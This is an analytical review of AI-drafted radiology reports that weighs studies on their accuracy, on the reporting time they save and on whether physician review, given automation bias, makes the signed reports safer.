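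The share of reports rated "acceptable" is closer to what a hospital needs to know, but it is an average over all the cases, so a report that misses a rare emergency barely changes it. In the emergency study by Lim and colleagues, AIRead's reports were acceptable more often than the radiologists', but AIRead missed two of the nine pneumothoraces, as did the radiologists.

Ratings for clear language are the least informative about safety. In the same study, Lingshu failed to report a large pneumothorax on the right in a 26-year-old man with chest pain. It missed all nine pneumothoraces in the set, but graders rated the language of its reports good or excellent 88.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the radiologists' reports. A reviewer who judged the drafts by how well they read would have had little reason to doubt them.

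Even expert graders disagree about which errors are serious. Lim and colleagues measured their three graders' agreement on a 3b score with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.39 across all reports and only 0.07 for AIRead's. It tends to be low when the event is rare, as 3b scores were for AIRead, but the graders still seldom picked the same AIRead reports as dangerous.

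### The trouble with treating radiologists' reports as the truth

Most automatic scores treat the report in the patient's file as the truth, as Northwestern's pneumothorax test did. Such a score doesn't count findings that both the radiologist and the AI missed, and it counts a real nodule that only the AI found as an error of commission. It also can't be used to compare the AI with radiologists, because it assumes their reports are correct.

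Radiologists' own reports are often flawed. In *CXR-LLaVA*, graders found 12% of the original radiologists' reports unacceptable, against 22% of the AI's. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* puts error rates in busy Chinese hospitals as high as 15% to 20%, and estimates that 3% to 5% of those errors risk a delayed diagnosis or harm, which is at most 1% of all reports. Lim's graders gave the radiologists' reports a 3b in about one rating in seven, which suggests that the error rate depends heavily on what counts as a serious error.

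In one *HealthAgentBench* case, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the expected answer for five of six possible abnormalities on a CT scan but found no hiatal hernia, a bulge of the stomach into the chest. The reference listed one, so the test counted the whole case as a failure. Because the reference labels came from a written report, only an independent clinical review could establish whether the model or the label was wrong.

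Reports can instead be checked against a better scan, such as CT. Hong and colleagues compared their model with radiologists' annotations of the radiographs and found that it detected 181 of 190 pneumothoraces (95.3%), but the 190 did not include any that the annotators could not see. Lim and colleagues used same-day CT scans, and both AIRead's and the radiologists' reports look much less complete by that standard. The radiologists reported 43.1% of the pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) and 20.5% of the nodules or masses. AIRead reported 68.3% and 36.6%, but with more false alarms than the radiologists for both findings.

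CT is a strict standard for checking a radiograph report, however, and a radiologist can also leave out a finding that they saw but thought unimportant. The radiologists' very short reports mentioned only 21.3% of the enlarged hearts, while AIRead mentioned 86.7%. Part of that difference is probably due to the radiologists' brevity rather than missed findings. For CT and MRI, there is often no better scan to check a report against. The benchmark for brain scans in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) still uses the original radiology reports as references when it tests report writing.

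### Where the errors concentrate

AI reports are much more reliable on normal radiographs than on abnormal ones. In *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 10,000 chest examinations from 67 American sites, scoring them automatically against the original reports. The highest share of reports without a significant error was 92% on normal examinations and 43% on abnormal ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the reference reports have the faults described above, but every model showed the gap.

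Overall accuracy depends heavily on the share of patients whose radiographs are normal. MedVersa, which did best on abnormal examinations, produced reports free of significant errors for 89% of normal radiographs and 43% of abnormal ones. At those rates, about 75% of its reports would meet that standard in a screening clinic where 70% of radiographs are normal, and 57% in a ward where 30% are normal. The 89% figure covers all normal radiographs, so it doesn't show how accurate the reports would be for those an AI might itself select as normal with high confidence.

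Results also vary by hospital. MedVersa ranked first at several sites and between 17th and 20th at others, so a good result at one hospital does not show that a model will work with another hospital's patients and equipment.

AI models have the most trouble with rare and subtle findings on abnormal radiographs. In the study by Lim and colleagues, all five models and the radiologists' reports missed all ten cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs that can indicate tuberculosis) and the single case of free air in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel. A physician correcting an AI draft is least likely to catch the errors that people also make. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* notes that Flamingo-CXR is also weak on rare conditions.

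Drafting models are also generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, Amy Hong told Palmer (2026) in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*. Hong, the Stanford assistant professor who led the study of 2,145 radiographs, has evaluated more than ten of these models. Developers find this weakness hard to test because a draft can mention thousands of different findings, each with a place, a severity and a possible change since the last image. In multiple-choice questions set by Mall and colleagues, Harrison.ai's newest model chose the wrong side of the body about one time in seven, and GPT-5.4 did so about one time in eight.

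Change over time is the largest gap in the evidence, because many tests leave it out. Lim and colleagues excluded patients whose reports compared the radiograph with an earlier one. Jeong and colleagues supplied only the current examination. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports a similar objection to another study from Paul Babyn and Scott Adams of the University of Saskatchewan, who noted that the specialised model saw one radiograph at a time and could not compare it with previous images. When a patient in intensive care has a chest tube, the doctor who orders the daily radiograph mostly wants to know whether the pneumothorax is smaller than yesterday, and a model could score well in these studies without being tested on that.

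## How much time does an AI draft save?

Correcting the errors in an AI draft takes time, and so does reading the parts that are right. A draft saves time only if this review burden is smaller than the work of dictating the report from scratch. On average, that happens when

D > R + p × F

where D is the time to dictate a report, R is the time to read the draft, p is the share of drafts that need fixing and F is the time an average fix takes.

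Suppose, with invented numbers, that dictating a report takes 60 seconds, reading an AI draft takes 15 and fixing one takes 90. If one draft in five needs fixing, reading and fixing take an average of 15 + 0.2 × 90 = 33 seconds per report, which saves 27 seconds. If half need fixing, the average rises to 60 seconds and the drafts save no time, and if more than half do, dictating is faster.

The formula leaves out the time spent looking at the image, because the radiologist has to do that with or without a draft. If looking also takes 60 seconds, the radiologist in the example needs 93 seconds per report instead of 120. The draft cuts writing time by 45% but total time by only 22.5%, so two studies that time different parts of the job can report different percentages for the same time saved.

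Dictation time varies too. If a radiologist can insert a template for a normal chest and sign within 10 seconds, a draft that takes 15 seconds to read is slower. Long drafts have the same problem. In the Seoul comparison by Lim and colleagues, the wordiest model's drafts typically take more than a minute to read at an ordinary pace.

The formula also counts only the errors that the radiologist notices. A radiologist who signed every draft unread would save the most time, so a time saving means little unless the researchers also checked the signed reports for errors.

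### Radiographs at Northwestern

Huang and colleagues timed radiologists in their routine work with and without AI drafts. They compared 11,980 radiographs reported with an AI draft between November 2023 and April 2024 to the last 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the drafts. Both sets had the same mix of chest and other radiographs.

Average documentation time fell from 189.2 seconds to 159.8 with AI drafts, a saving of 15.5%. Three minutes is a long time to dictate a radiograph report, so these figures probably include some of the time spent looking at the images. A control group of radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change over a similar period, so the saving is unlikely to come from the whole department getting faster.

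Report quality does not seem to have fallen. Radiologists graded 800 reports, half from before AI drafting began and half from after, without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no significant difference in accuracy or wording. Addenda were about as rare as before. With only 200 chest and 200 other reports from each period, the grading would not reliably detect a small rise in rare but serious errors.

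The radiologists edited heavily, with median word error rates of 0.31 for chest radiographs and 0.63 for the rest. For three-quarters of the chest drafts, the word changes came to at least 16% of the draft's length, so the share of drafts that needed some change was far above the break-even point in the example. The drafts still saved time, so most of the changes must have been quick. If dictating a report takes 60 seconds and reading a draft takes 15, drafts save time even when all of them need fixing, as long as the average fix takes under 45 seconds. Many of the edits probably only changed the phrasing.

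Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the time saved differed between chest and other radiographs, even though drafts for the others were edited twice as much. But only 18% of the readings were of other body parts, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists could choose when to use a draft and may have done so more often for easier images, and the matching did not account for difficulty. The margin of error is also wide, at 21.5 seconds either way, so the true average saving could be as low as 8 seconds or as high as 51.

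Some of that uncertainty comes from differences between radiologists, whose individual changes Huang and colleagues plot. Only 12 radiologists read the chest radiographs, and they used the drafts unevenly, with the middle half contributing between 49 and 938 readings each. The saving stayed near 30 seconds whichever radiologist the researchers excluded, so no single person produced the result. Individual radiologists can still save or lose time, as they did when Pellegrini and colleagues tested type-ahead suggestions.

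Huang and colleagues report a total saving of more than 63 hours and a cut from about 79 shifts to 67, but these figures don't agree. Saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 radiographs comes to about 98 hours, which matches twelve eight-hour shifts, so the 63 hours may come from a different calculation. Even 98 hours over 23 weeks is only about four hours a week for the whole group.

### A much larger saving in Singapore

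Sridharan's *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes a 2026 study at Changi General Hospital that found a much larger effect. Eight board-certified radiologists reported 1,054 chest radiographs in their usual way, in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, they reported the same radiographs with AI. Detection software looked for ten findings and presented each one for the radiologist to accept or reject, and a reporting tool put the accepted findings into a structured template. The radiologists could add anything else as free text.

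The median time from opening a radiograph to finalising its report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The saving shrank from 88% for radiographs with no findings to 43% for those with three or more, as the formula predicts when there is more to check. Radiologists changed the AI's findings on about 49% of radiographs, mostly by removing one. That is almost exactly the break-even rate in the invented example, but here a fix often took only one click.

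The result for normal radiographs is harder to explain. Their median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds, including the time spent looking at the image, which a draft shouldn't shorten. An experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds to recognise a normal chest, in which case dictation and software took up most of the original two minutes. The radiologists may also have looked less carefully once the AI had found nothing, or remembered some of the images from the first session. Sridharan's team did not test the accuracy of the reports, so the study can't separate these explanations.

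The time saving is also uncertain because the hospital's image store timed the first, unaided session and the AI platform timed the second, assisted one. The image store probably rounded its times, since the unaided medians are all whole minutes and the assisted ones are not. The AI also moved the most urgent radiographs to the top of the worklist. Because the new order came together with the drafts, nobody can say how much of the gain came from the drafts. Radiologists may well go faster through a run of images that the AI has sorted as normal, even without drafts.

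### CT scans

CT reports are longer than radiograph reports, so a draft replaces more dictation and should save more time. Northwestern's follow-up study fits this. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes results that Jonathan Huang's group prepared for a radiology conference. The study covered 52,230 CT exams, mostly of the brain, abdomen and chest, and compared AI-assisted readings from January to April 2025 with earlier readings by the same radiologists. The drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the total, which implies that a report had taken about 24 minutes without them. The rate of addenda did not change. This study was not randomised either.

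Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice, has the largest but least detailed set of results. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, reports that Nina Kottler, one of the practice's AI leaders, described an analysis of eight million CT and X-ray reports. Drafts improved efficiency by 20% on CT and about 31% on X-rays, whereas Northwestern's larger percentage gain was on CT. Hall doesn't define efficiency. If it means reports per hour, a 31% gain is a 24% cut in the time per report. Neither figure shows whether the practice compared the same radiologists or similar cases.

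In a reader study reported in *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a CT report model at a hospital whose data they had not used for training. Three junior radiologists (licensed for less than five years) and three mid-level radiologists (five to ten years) drafted reports with and without the model. On chest CT, the juniors were about 28% faster with it and the mid-level radiologists about 31%. On abdominal CT, the gains were only 16% and 6%, respectively.

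Two senior radiologists who did not know which reports had involved AI judged the assisted abdominal reports to be about 11% more complete and 9% more accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the quality and speed results have the same cause. The abdomen holds many organs, and the model pointed out small, easily missed findings, such as kidney cysts, which the radiologists then had to check. In the formula, a draft with more correct findings has a longer review time. A hospital that judged the model only by speed would undervalue it on abdominal scans.

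A 50% saving comes from a much weaker comparison. In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that Nvidia had helped to build. Two experienced radiologists interpreted ten CT scans of the chest or abdomen, reading each scan first without AI and then, after a short distraction, with the AI's report and written reasoning. Their average reported time fell from 26.25 minutes to 13.13, but they already knew what was on the scan the second time and could skip much of the work of looking. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that memory and the fixed order may have influenced the benefit. The remaining 13 minutes may be more informative, since they suggest that checking a CT draft is slow even for someone who has just read the scan.

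These studies also timed people in different jobs:

| Study | Whose time | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, radiographs | Radiologists working without a trainee | 189.2 s | 159.8 s |
| Carey, CT at Northwestern | Radiologists in routine practice | About 24 min, implied | 5.7 min less |
| Sridharan, chest radiographs | Board-certified radiologists finalising their own reports | 2 min (median) | 32 s (median) |
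| Wang and colleagues, chest CT | Junior / mid-level radiologists writing drafts | 379.5 s / 539 s | 271.5 s / 373 s |
| Wang and colleagues, abdominal CT | Junior / mid-level radiologists writing drafts | 467 s / 442.5 s | 391.5 s / 415 s |
| Myronenko and colleagues, CT | Two experienced radiologists, on their second look | 26.25 min | 13.13 min |

None of these studies timed a senior physician reviewing a draft that a junior had prepared with AI. Wang and colleagues timed only the people who write the drafts. So did the Wuhan-led trial by Bai and colleagues, in which AI drafts also sped up the juniors. In a department where one physician drafts and another signs, the time spent on a report includes both people's work. The more complete abdominal reports might have saved the seniors some corrections, or given them more findings to verify. The seniors in the *Astra* study scored the reports,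 but nobody measured how long signing them would have taken.

### When a draft costs time

Huang, Zhu and Ni found mixed effects on workload in their review. Their clearest case against drafting is a 2024 study by Serapio and colleagues, in which a language model wrote impressions from the findings of several kinds of examination. Radiologists took an average of 18.29 seconds to edit a model's impression and 12.20 seconds to edit one written by a radiologist. They changed an average of 12.32 words in the model's impressions and 5.74 in the radiologists'.

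The study compared editing the model's impressions with editing a colleague's, so using the model may still have been quicker than writing an impression from scratch. The study bears more directly on replacing a human drafter with an AI, where the AI's text has to be as easy to correct as the human's. The model's impressions took 50% longer to correct.

Tools that work from written findings can also save time. The same review describes a brain MRI study in which AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, with a larger benefit for junior radiologists. The time saved was small, but diagnostic performance also improved.

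For ultrasound, no one seems to have compared the time needed with a draft to the time needed to write the report from scratch. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested drafts for liver and gallbladder scans. Radiologists spent an average of 68.4 seconds editing each draft. By the formula, a draft saves time only if writing the same report from scratch takes longer than the editing plus any separate reading time, but Guo and colleagues did not time writing from scratch.

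In one study, radiologists trying to guess whether a person or an AI had written a report spent 1.18 minutes on each unedited AI report and 1.82 minutes on each edited one. The longer time suggests only that editing made the guess harder, not that AI drafts slow down review. The radiologists identified the unedited AI reports 85% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 46% after editing.

Even accurate drafts may save little time if the physician feels obliged to check everything. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, call this the "accountability paradox". Three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. They changed only about 8% of the content and found no safety-critical problems. But their average rating for time and effort saved was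 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant the same as writing by hand. Zhang and colleagues conclude that physicians who are fully responsible for a report must verify all of it, however accurate the draft is.

This small study was outside radiology and relied on physicians' accounts of time instead of measurements. Its argument still explains well why the saving is limited. In radiology, verifying a draft means reading the whole image, so a careful radiologist can still save the writing time but no more, which is consistent with Northwestern's 15.5%. The 12 seconds spent on normal radiographs in Singapore suggest that radiologists may not always check a draft fully, even when they are responsible for the report. If the largest savings come from radiologists who look less, they come partly at the expense of safety.

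### Do patients get their results sooner?

None of these studies measured how long patients waited or whether they were treated sooner. A patient's wait includes the time the scan spends in the queue and the time before the treating doctor reads the report, and cutting half a minute from reporting hardly shortens either.

If a radiologist has 100 radiographs waiting and an AI draft saves 29.4 seconds on each, the last report comes out 49 minutes earlier and the average one about 25 minutes earlier. This holds only if the radiologist spends the saved time on the same list. A department that uses it to take on more scans or cut staff may have the same wait as before.

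In the Singapore study, the mean turnaround time fell from 876 minutes to 82. Sridharan's team started the clock when a radiologist began a reporting session, and they warn that the result does not measure how long patients wait. Faster reporting can't explain most of the drop. Split evenly, the radiographs come to about 132 per radiologist. Even if each radiologist had reported a full share in one sitting, saving about 1.5 minutes per radiograph would have brought the average report forward by about an hour and a half, not 13 hours. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between the two sessions, since the first followed live routine work and the second used a saved set of images.

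Sorting the worklist by urgency is a more plausible way to shorten the waits that matter most. In the unaided session, the radiographs that the AI rated critical waited about as long as the normal ones. When the AI sorted the list, the median turnaround was 19 minutes for critical radiographs and 64 minutes for normal ones. Only 28 radiographs were critical, however.

Northwestern's silent trial of its pneumothorax search also suggests that moving urgent scans up the queue can save more time than drafting reports faster. The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the scan, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the clinical team. In one case, the team treating a hospital patient for suspected pneumonia learned of a visible pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level dropped sharply, 11 hours after the radiograph. Moving that radiograph to the front of the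 queue could have saved hours, while a faster draft would have saved about half a minute.

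## Does a physician's review make an AI draft safe?

A draft that saves half a minute is a bad bargain if it makes the signed report less accurate. People who favour the assistant role expect the reverse, because a physician still looks at every image before sign-off. Their safety argument runs like this:

1. AI drafts contain errors.
2. A physician who looks at the image while reviewing the draft catches most of those errors.
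3. The physician also knows things that the AI doesn't, about this patient and about rare diseases.
4. So the signed report is safer than the draft.

The grading tests already settle the first premise, since radiologists found errors in every model's drafts.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though, because a reviewer can also make a good draft worse by deleting a true finding or adding a false one. Suppose a share e of drafts are wrong, the reviewer fixes a share c of those, and the reviewer spoils a share h of the drafts that were right. The share of signed reports that are wrong is then

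e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of drafts are wrong, and the reviewer fixes 60% of those but spoils 5% of the correct ones. Review cuts the error rate from 20% to 12%. If the same reviewer checks drafts from a better model that is wrong only 5% of the time, the error rate after review is 6.75%, higher than the 5% without review. The reviewer is no worse than before, but has fewer errors to fix and more correct drafts to spoil.

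So the argument can hold for one model but not its successor. Testing it properly would require all three numbers, and most studies measure only some of them.

### Signed reports with and without a draft

The largest study to compare the quality of reports signed with the help of an AI draft and reports written without one comes from Aidoc, which sells imaging AI to hospitals. Its First Read software, which is still investigational, drafts reports on CT scans and chest radiographs. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had started as First Read drafts, and scored each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER.

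| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest radiographs: reviewer agreed | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest radiographs: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc presents the result as a 45% reduction in important discrepancies on CT and 31% on chest radiographs. In absolute terms, that is 20 fewer per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 radiographs. If the effect is real, it's large enough to matter to a hospital that reads hundreds of thousands of scans a year.

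Aidoc, which has an interest in the outcome, calls the study preliminary. Blinding keeps the reviewers from favouring First Read, but it doesn't make the two groups of cases alike. If radiologists chose when to use a draft, they may have used it on easier scans, or the radiologists who used drafts most may have been better readers to begin with. Peer review can also miss errors because the reviewer sees the finished report. A fluent report that omits a small nodule may mislead the reviewer just as the draft misled the radiologist.

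Even if these figures are accurate, they compare only signed reports. They suggest that radiologists do better with a draft than without one, but they don't show how many errors the radiologists removed from the drafts, so we can't tell from them whether the review made the reports safe. Northwestern's much smaller blinded grading, which found no change in quality, has the same limit.

### How many errors does a reviewer catch?

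The direct way to test physician review is to put known errors into drafts and see whether reviewers correct them. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues came close to this in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024). They took 20 chest CT scans from a public collection and had GPT-4 draft a report for each by fitting the original report's findings into a normal template. In half the cases, GPT-4 also introduced one to three errors, such as false or missing findings. A board-certified radiologist and two residents each read all 20 scans, starting from a draft for half of them and from a blank normal template for the rest. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

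The median time from opening a case to signing fell from 573 seconds to 435. Reports that began as drafts averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for reports that began as templates, but the difference was not statistically significant. Over 59 reports, those averages come to about eight and eleven errors, so the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

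The readers must have caught some of the planted errors, since about 15 of the 30 drafts they worked from contained at least one, but the study doesn't show that they caught them all. Acosta and colleagues counted the errors in the signed reports without checking whether each planted error was still there. A planted error too minor to count as clinically significant could have stayed in without affecting the result.

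The study design also made the drafts easier to work with than real AI drafts. Half of them were copies of a radiologist's correct findings, which no current model produces as reliably. The software highlighted every abnormal statement in the draft, right or wrong. This helps a reader check for false findings, but the software could not highlight findings that GPT-4 had removed.

The three readers also responded very differently. One cut the average time from 717 seconds to 398, another saved about 40 seconds, and the third slowed from an average of 947 seconds to 1,015. They rated their likelihood of recommending the system at 5, 9 and 10 on a scale of one to ten. Four of the researchers work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which Rajpurkar co-founded.

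### Automation bias

Automation bias is the reason to doubt that reviewers catch most errors, and the clearest evidence comes from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right score about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 46%.

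Those gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate the harm from a wrong suggestion alone. They also come from a single score on a scale, whereas a drafted report makes dozens of statements. Nobody knows whether having more statements leaves reviewers less suspicious of each one or gives them more chances to notice a problem.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern by experience. Inexperienced readers detected 69% of aneurysms (bulges in the wall of a blood vessel) unaided and all of them with AI, but the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%. That drop was not statistically significant, though it would be expected if novices accepted the AI's false alarms along with its correct detections. Moderately experienced readers detected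 about the same share of aneurysms with the AI as without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

Senior radiologists sign most reports, but their experience doesn't settle whether a reviewed AI draft is safe. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that years of experience did not reliably predict which of 140 radiologists gained from AI when reading chest radiographs. Whether the AI was right mattered much more, and wrong predictions made the radiologists' readings worse.

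### Five radiologists and one model

In late 2023, Amy Hong's group had five radiologists report 758 chest radiographs from a public collection, first without help and then starting from a draft by AIRead. MedImaging International's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* (2025) reports that average reading time fell from 34.2 seconds to 19.8 with the drafts. It also reports that, on a subset of 258 radiographs, the radiologists' sensitivity for pleural lesions (abnormalities of the lining around the lungs) rose from 77.7% to 87.4%.

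The more interesting result is what happened to the differences between the radiologists:

| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest reader | 54.2% to 80.7% | 71.1% to 80.8% |
| Specificity, lowest to highest reader | 84.9% to 93.4% | 85.2% to 87.3% |

The weakest reader's sensitivity rose by at least 17 points, a large gain for that reader's patients, while the highest sensitivity among the five readers hardly changed. The most specific reader went from clearing 93.4% of healthy cases to 87.3% or fewer, which roughly doubled that reader's false alarms. All five ended with similar sensitivity and specificity, most likely because they all worked from the same draft.

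In one example, the AI draft for a radiograph described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars from an old infection. Before seeing the draft, three of the five radiologists had reported a nodule. Afterwards only one did, and the other four used the AI's term, according to AuntMinnie. If the AI was right, the patient avoids an unnecessary follow-up scan. If it was wrong, four of the five reports lack the word most likely to prompt a follow-up scan.

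One reader in the study stayed sceptical of the drafts throughout and became slower with them, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that the study always put the unaided session first and that its corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

In a follow-up on what happens as people get used to the drafts, five radiologists read 756 public chest radiographs with drafts from KARA-CXR, a related model. The share of drafts they accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2% during the experiment, and reading time fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. They accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal radiographs and 52.6% for abnormal ones.

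The model did not change during the experiment, so unless the later radiographs were easier, the radiologists' behavior had changed. They may have learned which differences in wording weren't worth correcting, or they may have started checking less. Hong's group notes that the growing comfort "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports" and doubts that the gains are large enough to matter clinically. A rise of under six points is small, but it happened within one experiment, and a radiologist in a hospital would use the drafts for years.

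### Where the eyes go

In Khoobi's eye-tracking study, published in *Radiology* in 2026, four novices (medical students and new residents) looked at each radiograph for an average of 28.4 seconds when they typed a report, 16.5 seconds when they filled in an empty template and 8.8 seconds when the AI had filled it in. The times for four more experienced residents changed much less, at 8.1, 6.1 and 6.5 seconds. Khoobi and colleagues found no significant difference between the empty and the AI-filled template on any eye-tracking measure, so the template probably accounts for most of the novices' drop.

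The novices spent less than a third as long looking, yet their agreement with the expert panel rose from 0.54 to 0.71 on the study's scale, the same as the experienced residents. Looking less did no harm on average because the AI was usually right. But the average can hide the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the ones the reviewer is there to catch.

Reading times from routine practice suggest that radiologists' attention is most likely to slip when the AI finds nothing. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed the reading of 18,680 chest radiographs with and without an AI tool. When the AI found nothing, radiologists using it took 10.8 seconds instead of 13.1. When it did find something, they were no faster. Reading faster when the AI finds nothing is nearly always reasonable, because most of those radiographs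 are clear. But it also means that radiologists spend less time on the images where the AI may have missed a finding.

### What the physician knows

The claim that physicians bring knowledge of the patient has decent support. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists assess chest radiographs with and without the patient's clinical information, and with and without an AI's predictions. The clinical information improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so.

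But a developer can give the same information to the AI. Northwestern's model already receives the reason for the examination and an earlier image, while AIRead had neither in Hong's reader study. A physician reviewing AIRead's drafts therefore has a larger advantage over the AI than one reviewing Northwestern's. That advantage will probably shrink further as hospitals connect these models to patient records, though what a physician learns from a phone call with the ordering doctor is harder to give to a model.

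A physician's review is a weaker safeguard for rare disease than it sounds. In the Seoul comparison, the radiologists missed the same rare findings as the models, although some may have been invisible on a radiograph. A physician can apply knowledge of a rare disease only after noticing that something is wrong.

A better reason to expect a second reader to help is that people and AI miss different things. *Real-World Study* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a September 2026 study of an AI tool for detecting brain aneurysms, and *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives the figures. The AI's sensitivity was 84.6% and the radiologists' was 71.8%. But when the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the AI. The AI found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists missed.

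These percentages fit a total of 195 aneurysms, not counting any that both missed. Both found 110, the AI alone found 55 and the radiologists alone found 30. The same arithmetic gives 46 false alarms for the AI and 11 for the radiologists. The two readings together therefore found more aneurysms than either did alone. A radiologist who checked only the AI's output would have missed up to 30, and one who ignored it would have missed 55.

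But the gain depends on the radiologist reading the scan separately from the AI. If the radiologist had started from the AI's text, some of those 30 might also have gone unnoticed, for the same reason that Hong's five readers converged. This AI was a detection tool for scans of blood vessels, and the results may differ for drafted reports on chest radiographs.

### When the AI alone does better

The hardest objection to the assistant role is that a physician's review may make the AI's draft worse. If the AI is more accurate than most physicians, a physician who overrules it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

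In several studies, AI alone has outperformed readers working with its help. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, American radiologists rated the suspicion of cancer on screening CT scans. AI help raised their average score for telling cancers from harmless scans from 0.70 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AI alone scored higher than every radiologist working unaided, and higher than all but one of them working with its help. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, a 2023 study of chest radiographs, the AI alone significantly outperformed three readers, with and without its help. Khoobi's AI also did better alone than the readers did with its help.

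Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes their radiologists made when combining the AI's view with their own. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight, and they treated it as independent of theirs. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint smudge and suspects pneumonia, and the AI also reports pneumonia because of the same smudge. The agreement feels like confirmation, but both opinions rest largely on the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues argue that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. Rajpurkar, a co-author, later based his proposal for separate roles on similar findings.

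I don't think the objection rules out using AI-drafted reports to assist physicians, but it weakens the claim that a physician's review is a safeguard by definition.

The studies on this question mostly measure narrow tasks, such as rating the suspicion of cancer or grading a few listed findings. Khoobi's AI had an advantage because its developers had trained it on radiographs from the same hospital to fill in the same template that the expert panel used. The researchers had also told the readers that the AI was a work in progress. Six of the eight reported low trust in it, so they may have overruled it more often than they would an established product. Most models still trail radiologists at the broader task of writing a complete report. AIRead's lead in Seoul is the main exception.

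Evidence from routine practice also reflects more favourably on physicians who overrule AI. Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, ran Aidoc's software for detecting pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) on its CT scans, and radiologists could see the software's answer. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports agreement on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, an earlier AuntMinnie article on the study, reports that the AI was right in 23% of the disagreements.

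Those figures imply about 715 disagreements, in which the radiologist was right about 550 times and the AI about 165 times. In the terms of the formula above, overruling the AI repaired about 1.7% of the scans and damaged about 0.5%. That is a net benefit, but 165 wrong answers about a possible blood clot in the lung are not trivial, and Northwell's researchers recommended a quality check for disagreements. The figures also don't measure automation bias, because a radiologist who wrongly accepts the AI's answer is counted as agreeing with it.

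Whether the physician improves on the AI depends on the finding and the model. When the AI outperforms most radiologists on a single, well-defined finding, a hospital should want the physician to explain each override. For the rest of the report, the physician's corrections probably still do more good than harm.

### Safeguards for reviewers

**Reading the images before seeing the draft** is the safeguard with the most evidence, though all of it is indirect. The veterinary radiologists who recorded their own diagnoses first were less swayed by the AI's predictions. For lung nodules on CT, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a systematic review, reports that reading first raises sensitivity by about two percentage points but takes extra time. With drafted reports the loss of time would be greater, because a radiologist who has already formed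 and recorded an opinion has done much of the work that the draft was meant to save. A hospital could ask for less, such as one click for "normal" or "abnormal" before the draft opens. That would preserve an independent judgement on whether the scan is normal, where omissions do the most harm, but nobody seems to have tested it.

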